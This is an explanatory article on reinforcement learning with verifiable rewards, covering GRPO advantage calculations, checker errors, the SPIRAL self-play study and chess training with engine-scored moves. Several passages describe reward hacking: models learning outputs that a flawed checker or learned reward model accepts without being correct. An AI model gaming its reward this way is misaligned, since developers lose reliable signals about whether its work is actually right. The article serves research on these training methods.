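# Training language models by reinforcement learning on game results, symbolic mathematics and physics simulation

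## How a checker's verdict trains a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token at a time according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers problems, a second program checks the answers, and an update to the model makes the answers that passed more probable. The second program is a checker, which most papers call a verifier. A checker can apply the rules of a game, compare a formula with an answer key, or calculate how far a loaded beam bends and compare that with the model's figure.

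The method suits problems that are easier to check than to solve. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where completing a puzzle can be hard but checking that a filled grid obeys the rules is simple. Nobody has to write worked solutions, and one short checker works for any number of puzzles. But the model gets no other information about what its developers wanted, so if the checker is flawed, the model learns from its errors too.

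### One round of training

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole output, so one can also think of the policy as a probability distribution over complete outputs.

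Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. They collect good example outputs and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until those outputs become more probable. Somebody has to supply the examples. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a checker, and one round of it goes like this:

1. The model produces several complete outputs for the same prompt. Each one is a rollout. (In a game, a rollout is one complete game.)
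2. The checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is an outcome reward: it depends on the final result only, and the steps on the way earn nothing by themselves.
3. The training program compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average for that prompt. The result, after scaling, is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update to the parameters raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

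The next round starts from the changed model. Step 4 uses ordinary calculus. For each rollout, the training program computes which small change to the parameters would raise the output's probability fastest, multiplies that change by the rollout's advantage, and averages the results over the rollouts. Every token in a rollout usually shares the same advantage, so a solution that takes a wrong turn, backs out and still reaches the right answer becomes more probable as a whole, including the wrong turn.

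The Chinese company DeepSeek used about five million rollouts to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

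### The advantage, worked through

The standard recipe for steps 3 and 4 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it simplified, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict rewards and serve as the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the group of rollouts. The advantage of a rollout is

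A = (r − m) / s

where r is the rollout's reward, m is the mean of the rewards in its group, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean.

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the prompt "Add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20", and two of them end in the correct answer, 210. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two correct rollouts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

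Now suppose that one of the six wrong rollouts ends in 2100, and that the checker accepts any rollout whose last line contains the characters "210". Three rollouts now have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. The three accepted rollouts each get about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77. The rollout that ends in 2100 therefore gets the same upward push as the two right ones, although a correct checker would have given it −0.58. The two right ones also get a smaller upward push than they would have with a correct checker.

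A better update rule would not fix this, because the reward lacks the necessary information. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the general point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training maximizes the probability that the checker accepts an output, and that this probability is the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

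With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of the group that passed. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write them as √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one, where p is that share. For groups of eight this gives:

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
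|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

A lone success on a hard prompt gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy prompt gets a large negative one. In the top and bottom rows, where all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it took computing time. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

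Yu and colleagues, in *DAPO* (2025), deal with this by sampling more prompts than they need and discarding those on which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. This keeps each batch useful but doesn't help with the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no success about 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal. This kind of reinforcement learning works on problems that the model already solves occasionally, which is one practical reason to do some supervised fine-tuning first.

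### The KL penalty

GRPO limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in any one update, but many small updates can still move the model far from where it started. Many training set-ups therefore include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is the average, over outputs that the current model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the frozen copy's. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the current model concentrates on outputs that the frozen copy would rarely produce. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a weight that the developers choose. Srivastava and Aggarwal say the penalty is meant to keep the model from degenerating into gibberish that happens to score well because of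 a flaw in the reward.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the penalty matters. Lambert and colleagues, in *Tulu 3* (2024), tried a range of penalty weights and found that with lower weights, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score over a broad set of benchmarks typically fell. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. By late 2025, many implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

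The penalty cannot replace a better checker, because it measures only distance from the frozen copy, regardless of whether an answer is right. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no correction based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts, this penalty included, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer right answers. Such a guarantee requires extra information about which accepted answers are correct.

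### Measuring the result: pass@k

Researchers usually report the results of training as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw n samples, more than k, and calculate the fraction of all possible selections of k samples that contain a correct one. With the eight rollouts above, two of them right, there are 70 ways to choose four. Fifteen of those contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 55/70, or 0.79, compared with 0.68 from the simple formula.

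Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is on a single try, while pass@100 is closer to a measure of what it can do at all. In Chen and colleagues' test, a code model solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Training on checked outcomes can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, so that after many attempts the trained model has solved fewer distinct problems than the original. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pass@k inversion. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore doesn't show whether the model can do something new or has only become more consistent at what it could already do.

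### What the checker looks at

The checker for a game examines the final state. In noughts and crosses, the program tracks the board, rejects illegal moves, and checks after the last move whether either side has three in a row. It needs no answer key because the rules define winning, and a correctly written program will not get the winner wrong. But the result also depends on the opponent, so a careless move that a weak opponent fails to exploit earns the same reward as a good one.

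Mathematical checkers test a formula, a number or a proof. For problems with a definite answer, the program extracts the last expression from the rollout, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the answer key. Algebra software can also recognize that x(x + 1) and x² + x are equal. A proof has no final value to compare, so it needs a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi stress that it does not check whether that statement captures the problem people meant to pose.

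In physics, the checker tests a computed quantity, such as how far a loaded shelf sags in the middle. It gets a trusted value, called the reference solution, from a textbook equation or a simulation, and accepts the model's answer if it differs from that value by no more than a set tolerance. With a reference of 4.00 millimetres and a tolerance of 1%, an answer of 4.03 passes and 4.05 fails. The tolerance is needed because numerical methods and rounding differ slightly. Choosing it takes judgement, since a tolerance that is too tight rejects sound calculations and one that is too loose can let a wrong formula pass. If there is no reference solution, the checker can test whether the result obeys a law such as conservation of energy.

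### Wrong verdicts and partial checks

A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, like the 2100 that passed for 210. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of widely used mathematics checkers, one of which accepted answers that were off by 1 whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more.

A false negative is a right output that the checker rejects. For example, a quiz program that expects "1/2" might mark "0.5" as wrong. In the same audit, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the correct answer, so the worst one rejected nearly half. In the running example, if one of the two right rollouts had written "two hundred and ten" and the checker recognized only digits, it would accept just one rollout of the eight. The accepted rollout would get +2.65, and the rejected one would get −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones.

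Developers can design around some of these errors. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number and their checker doesn't have to parse complicated expressions. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. The change is probably worthwhile, even though a model with the wrong a, b and c can still get the right sum.

An incomplete check tests only part of what the designer wants, so an output can pass it and still fail on the rest. A spelling checker with no bugs can pass a letter that gives the wrong date for a meeting, because it isn't designed to check dates. Moya and colleagues describe the same problem in programming, where code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs the tests omit. Whether such a case counts as an error depends on the designer's aim. A lucky guess is correct if the aim is only a correct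 final answer, but if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi observe. Incomplete checks are harder to deal with than bugs because debugging the checker will not reveal what it leaves out; somebody has to notice the omission and write another test. The damage any of these errors does depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger it.

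### From human preferences to programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, begins with supervised fine-tuning. Next, a separate network called a reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. This works for advice or an essay, where no program could decide what is correct. But the score is a learned estimate, and under heavy training the language model can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using learned reward models on its reasoning tasks, along with the resources needed to retrain them. It did use them in one stage of training its general-purpose model, R1, to make it helpful and harmless, but only for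 the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

The shift to checkers happened within about a year. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO but still paired it with a learned reward model. That September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the o1 model and credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching it to use long chains of reasoning, but did not disclose the details. Two months later, Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in *Tulu 3*, where they replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward of 10 for a verified answer and 0 for anything else. Their gains were small. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller of two models improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the larger stayed at 93.5%.

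DeepSeek-R1 provided much stronger evidence for the approach in January 2025, with a published method that others could try to copy. When Yu and colleagues tried plain GRPO, they got only 30% on the AIME, against DeepSeek's 47% from the same base model. They reached 50% after several changes, which they released with their code and data. It also helped that a checker costs little to run and needs no human annotators, and that developers widely assumed it would be hard to fool. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method now underpins most open reasoning models. Human feedback remains in use, however. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained heavily on checked outcomes still go through a large amount of preference training.

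## Winning and losing as the reward: self-play in SPIRAL

When the rules of a game determine the reward, a model can play as many games as its training needs. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and the reward depends only on which side wins. The training contained no mathematics problems, yet the models' scores on mathematics tests rose, in some cases by a lot. *SPIRAL* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and other groups have since rerun it and built on it. These later results suggest that models learn something general from the games, but much less than *SPIRAL*'s headline numbers imply.

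### How a game becomes a reward

The three games come from TextArena, a library of text-based games for language models. TicTacToe is noughts and crosses. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip, gets one card, and can check, bet, call or fold; if nobody folds, the higher card wins. In Simple Negotiation, each player holds some wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which the two players value differently. They offer each other trades until the turns run out, and the program then compares the total value of each player's goods.

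Training repeats the following steps:

1. The training program picks a game and gives the model a description of the position, with a prompt that tells it which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program extracts the move, updates the game and hands the new position to the same model in the other role.
3. When the game ends, the winner's reward is +1 and the loser's is −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Nothing before the end earns a reward.
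4. An update makes what the winner wrote more probable and what the loser wrote less probable, after a correction for each player's role.

The paper does not specify what happens when the model attempts an illegal move, such as marking an occupied square. TextArena's *Create a Game* guide allows anything from a warning to loss of the game. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ends the game with a penalty of −10, where the best possible result is worth 4. A tutorial for another training library, *Train a reasoning model to play tic tac toe with PPO*, deducts only 0.1. Among arenas that compare finished models, *Game Arena* (2026) permits a few retries, while *MINDGAMES* (2026) makes a player forfeit one of its games after two invalid actions in a row.

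This gap in the paper matters because illegal moves were probably common at first. Before training, SPIRAL's games lasted 1.69 moves on average, although the quickest legal win at TicTacToe takes five. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, the main model in the study, won only 17.5% of its TicTacToe games against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. So part of what the model learned early was presumably just to give a legal move in the right format.

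### A separate baseline for each role

The player who moves first at TicTacToe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues correct for this with role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a running average of past rewards for each role in each game:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Here R is the player's reward, b is the baseline for that game and role, and A is the advantage. Suppose the first player's rewards average +0.5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the second player's rewards average −0.5, and the advantages are:

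| Result | Advantage when moving first | Advantage when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Draw | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Loss | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A draw thus counts as a mild failure for the first player and a mild success for the second. (The published algorithm updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes every advantage 5% smaller.) GRPO compares a rollout with others for the same prompt, but two games rarely follow the same moves for long, so a running average over past games is more practical. The formula also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

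With a single baseline for both roles, the average would always be zero, and every win would get +1 regardless of who moved first. When Liu and colleagues trained without separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. The text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and a typical output became just the word "bet" in an answer box. They report in one place that this collapse began within 100 steps and in another that it began after 200. Math accuracy fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With separate baselines, replies stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

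Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the model drifted towards very short replies. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so no term in the reward penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

### Scores before and after

Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors for the smallest model. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks: six of mathematics, plus GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had produced by playing itself. The average scores, in percent, were:

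| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model. More examples did not close the gap, as Qwen3-4B-Base still scored 39.7 with 52,000 games to imitate. Luck in a single run does not explain the gap either, since three runs with different random seeds gave 44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation.

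The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The last two gained far less, and had already had that kind of training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a stronger reasoning model.

The evidence that the three games complement each other is weak. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 after training on poker alone, about a point below its score after training on all three games. Training on TicTacToe alone gave 41.3, and negotiation alone gave 40.0. Training on TicTacToe and poker together gave 41.3, less than poker alone.

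### Fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained the model at poker against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that played random moves. The model's benchmark average was 29.6 after training against Mistral-Small-3 and 33.4 after training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Both are below the untrained model's 34.0, while self-play on the same game reached 43.4.

One likely reason is that a strong fixed opponent gives a weak model nothing to learn from. At step 16 the model won none of its games against Gemini. If every game ends in −1, the baseline approaches −1 too, and the advantages shrink towards zero. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about equally good. At three points in training, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

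The other reason, according to the paper, is that the model learned to exploit Gemini's particular weaknesses. The better evidence for this is that the model's scores on other tests did not improve as its win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The rise in win rate is weaker evidence by itself, because a model that had become good at poker would also win more often. The self-play model's win rate at poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a related model, also rose, from 6.25% to 62.5%.

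*SAGE* provides some independent evidence that an adapting opponent helps. One copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them, and the setter earns a reward only if it can give the correct answer and the solver fails. Removing the opponent while keeping the checked rewards cut the improvement by 40% to 70%.

### Do the games teach general reasoning?

To explain the transfer to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, look for types of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, which the paper describes as near-perfect transfer. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

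However, similar percentages in two places don't show that one caused the other. Competition problems often require splitting into cases anyway, and the analysis doesn't include a model trained on something other than games for comparison. A well-organized answer can also be wrong. One example in the paper asks for three cosmic ages rounded to the nearest power of ten. The fully trained model separates the three parts clearly but rounds the first to 20 minutes, which isn't a power of ten, and the paper marks every part as correct.

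The paper's evidence that each game trains its own skill has a similar problem. In Pig Dice, players roll for points and lose the turn's total if they roll a 1. The model trained on poker won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games against the models trained on the other two games, which Liu and colleagues attribute to probabilistic reasoning. But against Gemini-2.0-Flash in the same game, the untrained model won 0.2%, while all three trained models won between 97.6% and 98.8%, including the one that had only played TicTacToe. Most of the improvement can't be due to poker, and may simply come from learning how to take part in a text game.

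Gains on base models are hard to interpret because these models often score below their real ability when they do not present answers in the expected way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that wrapping questions in the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of some Qwen base models, and that much of their apparent gain from reinforcement learning was recovery from this drop (even random rewards raised their scores). Measurements of the same untrained model can also differ widely. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B-Base at 73.4%, and a later group put it at 65.8%. This 7.6-point difference is larger than the 4.8 points that SPIRAL added on the test.

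Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large such an effect can be. Lyu compared four pairs of models, each a base model and its version after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Where standard scoring programs showed a clear gain, it averaged 22.5 points. The gain fell to 4.0 points when one program read both models' answers wherever they appeared in the text. In these comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from writing answers in the box where the standard programs looked; across all comparisons with a nonzero reported gain, the share was 75%. SPIRAL's models also put their moves in such a box, so they practice this in every game. But Lyu did not test SPIRAL, and found almost no such effect on free-form mathematics, where both versions already boxed their answers. Six of SPIRAL's eight benchmarks are free-form mathematics,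 so formatting may account for some of its gain but probably not most of it.

The later group, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base with the official code, and the gains were smaller:

| Benchmark | Before | After SPIRAL, rerun | Gain in the rerun | Gain in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | +10.1 |
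| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | +3.4 | +7.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | +1.4 | +8.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | −5.0 | +19.2 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | +18.0 | +13.2 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | +5.8 | +9.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | +6.7 | +11.3 |

The average gain over the eight tests is 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of it comes from Minerva Math. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no particular reason to get the best results from SPIRAL. Their AIME and AMC scores also seem to come from single attempts at 30 or 40 problems, so one answer changes a score by about three points. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it makes the 10.5-point gain look optimistic.

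Tests on models already tuned to answer questions may be more informative. Yuan and colleagues used SPIRAL as a comparison on the tuned version of Qwen3-4B, and the model's average over seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8. Two tests account for the whole gain. One is the multiple-choice set AQUA, where the score rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. But the model scored 80.7% on AQUA without SPIRAL training when it took part in a debate between several models, so 39.8% probably understated what it could do.

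In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play in SPIRAL's three games, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 60.6. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text, gave 60.8. So for this model, imitating game play helped about as much as imitating work on other reasoning problems. Self-play on the three games, with SPIRAL's baselines, then added 1.9 points. On three other models it added 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points.

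SPIRAL's own results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 from games, and self-play afterwards added about two more points. So self-play on simple games probably improves reasoning outside games, by perhaps one or two points once a model has had other training. The ten-point gains on base models seem to come largely from things that other training would also have taught them. Games also don't replace practice in the subject itself. In *GIFT* (2026), a small model trained only on games scored about 10% on mathematics, compared with 28% to 37% when its training also included formal tasks.

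### What a win does not check

Suppose noughts has two in a row at TicTacToe and crosses fails to block, but noughts overlooks the winning square and crosses wins. Because crosses moved first, the baselines above give every token it wrote an advantage of +0.5, including the reasoning that missed the threat. Self-play may make this worse, since both sides are the same model and probably overlook the same things. Rewarding each move separately would allow the mistake to be penalized, but requires a way to judge moves, such as an engine-trained network in chess.

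Poker results also depend on the luck of the cards. A player with a jack who faces a bet should fold, because the jack cannot win and calling would lose two chips instead of one. But folding still loses the hand, and if the player goes on to lose the game, training makes that correct reasoning less probable. SPIRAL's baseline adjusts for the player's role but not for the cards. Good and bad cards should even out over many games, so luck mostly slows learning, whereas a shared blind spot can persist indefinitely. Li and colleagues reduce the effect of unequal positions by subtracting a score for the position at each move, so that a win from a strong position earns less than a win from a weak one.

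A win rate near 50% in self-play also doesn't measure strength, because two beginners would produce it just as two experts would, so outside opponents are needed. SPIRAL's average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. The model clearly improved, but Gemini-2.0-Flash is not a strong opponent, since it loses a quarter of its TicTacToe games to random moves. Yuan and colleagues used a tougher test, with 1,000 games against either a search program or a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

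Feng and colleagues object that a win can come from a rule of thumb such as "king beats queen" just as well as from a calculation useful elsewhere. Their method, Stratagem, uses GPT-4 to grade the reasoning. It multiplies the advantage by a score between 0 and 1 for how general the reasoning is, then adds a smaller bonus or penalty for whether the reasoning develops over the game. In their tests, this raised the average over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks to about 43, compared with 37.5 for their rerun of SPIRAL. However, the reward again depends on a language model's grades, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. GPT-4's grades agreed fairly well with those of two other models on about 200 games, but that does not show they would remain reliable for a policy trained to score well on them.

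### Self-play since SPIRAL

GameSmith, from October 2026, is the most direct successor. It argues that three hand-written games are too few, and has a language model write new ones. This makes the checker less trustworthy, because code can run without errors and still implement the wrong rules. GameSmith therefore keeps the part of the program that assigns rewards fixed, and has a second model from a different family write its own version of each game from the same description. If the two versions ever disagree about a result in the test games, GameSmith discards the game. This process produced 26 new games, or 336 variants counting variations in rules, size and notation.

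Variety helped. With the number of example games held constant, imitation of 4 families of games gave an average of 59.1, and imitation of 23 families gave 63.5. But SPIRAL's running averages worked poorly with so many variants, since the model rarely plays any one of them. Scores peaked early and then mostly fell below their starting point. Li and colleagues replaced the running average with

b = (n·y + κ·m) / (n + κ)

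where y is the average reward in the n other games of the same kind in the current batch, m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size and the player's role, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. With five games of a kind and κ = 4, the two count equally: if the other four games average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. Together with the position scores, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 after imitation to 64.9, while SPIRAL's method reached 62.7 on the same games. Across four models the gain from this self-play stage was between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so even the improved version adds only a little to imitation.

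Other researchers have models write their own problems instead of playing board and card games. *SPICE* (2025) draws questions from documents and compares this approach with two earlier ones. In R-Zero, the model invents questions from scratch, while Absolute Zero uses only programming tasks so that running the code can check the answer. SAGE has a programming version with the same kind of check and a mathematics version in which another language model grades the answers. Running the code shows whether an answer is right however weak the opponent was, which a game result can't do for a single move.

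## Chess moves scored by an engine-trained network

A game's result doesn't show which of a player's moves were good, but chess engines, which calculate many moves ahead and play better than any human, can score every legal move in a position. A model can therefore receive a reward for a single move without finishing the game. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models this way. The models improved but plateaued well below the level of a good human player. Later work has shown that this was not a general limit.

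### Two ways to reward a move

The positions come from puzzles on Lichess, a free chess site. Each puzzle has one winning sequence of moves, and Hwang and colleagues split these sequences into 19,200 single positions, each with its best move. The prompt describes the position in a one-line notation called FEN, lists every legal move, and asks the model to reason and then choose one. GRPO compares eight rollouts per position. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, using one of two rewards:

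- The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the move matches the one listed in the puzzle and 0 otherwise.
- The graded reward is the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by a network with 270 million parameters.

An earlier project trained that network on 15 billion moves scored by Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. It solves 95.4% of puzzles. Both versions also add 0.1 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags, and 0.1 for writing in English.

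The test used 10,000 other puzzles and counted one as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. The graded reward usually did better than the all-or-nothing reward, with which the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model failed completely, presumably because they so rarely found the listed move. The graded reward also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. But all the models levelled off at 25% to 30% of the puzzles, while chess programs rated at 1800, the level of a strong club player, solve 66.5%. Training lasted only 150 steps, or one pass through the positions.

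Some of the published outputs show little understanding of chess. In one, the 3-billion-parameter model placed the black king "in the center square" when it was in the corner, described the winning move as "direct but risky", and then played it. The list of legal moves gave that move as Qg7#, where # means checkmate. In another, the 7-billion-parameter model took a defended pawn, a move that loses its queen, when it could have taken an undefended rook.

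Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models needed better examples of reasoning. They collected about 1,000 explanations from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned two of the models on them before reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but their performance levelled off at about the same level as before, and Llama ended up performing worse than it had without the examples.

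### Did the models know too little chess?

Hwang and colleagues then tested the original models on two basic tasks. The first was to give the position that results from playing one to five legal moves from a given position. All six models (the three above and their instruction-tuned versions) scored 0%. The second was to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned models scored 52% to 54%, barely better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that pretraining had taught the models too little chess, and that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities a model already has.

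The first test is strict, though, because one wrong character in the FEN line makes the whole answer wrong. A score of 0% therefore doesn't distinguish a model that can't track the pieces at all from one that misplaces a single pawn. FEN is also difficult for language models because their tokens don't line up with the squares. Better evidence comes from another experiment by Hwang and colleagues, in which the models learned nothing useful when the prompt left out the list of legal moves.

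They also found that training went much worse when the prompt wrote moves as a starting and an ending square, such as g6g7. They suggest this is because standard notation is more common in pretraining text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out another possible reason in *VAM*: standard notation marks checks with + and checkmates with #, which gives away part of the answer. If so, some of the 25% to 30% may come from reading these symbols.

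Knowing how the pieces move isn't enough to solve puzzles either. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named 98% of the pieces correctly and found 92% of their legal moves, but solved only 7.2% of full puzzles. o3 solved 55.6%, about twice the score at which Hwang and colleagues' models stopped improving.

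Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the pretraining explanation in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models from scratch on different amounts of human chess games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with an all-or-nothing reward. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation, although these models read and write only chess moves.

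The results only partly support the idea that reinforcement learning just amplifies existing abilities. On easy puzzles, it mainly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. Most of the gain in the larger models was still in reliability, since pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat.

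The o3 examples may have failed only because there were too few of them. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used about 39,000. The "master" is Stockfish, which supplies the best line of play. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then explains the line as if it were working out the solution itself. A model with 4 billion parameters scored near zero before fine-tuning, 20.1% after training on 8,000 explanations, 29.7% after 16,000 and 40.9% after 39,000. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 48.1%.

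These scores count only the first move of each puzzle, so they are not comparable with Hwang and colleagues' 25% to 30%. But they show that fine-tuning on enough explanations can help a great deal, and that reinforcement learning can then add to the gain. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 75.4%. The 2025 plateau therefore reflects small models, little chess-specific training and a short run, rather than the limit of what language models can do at chess.

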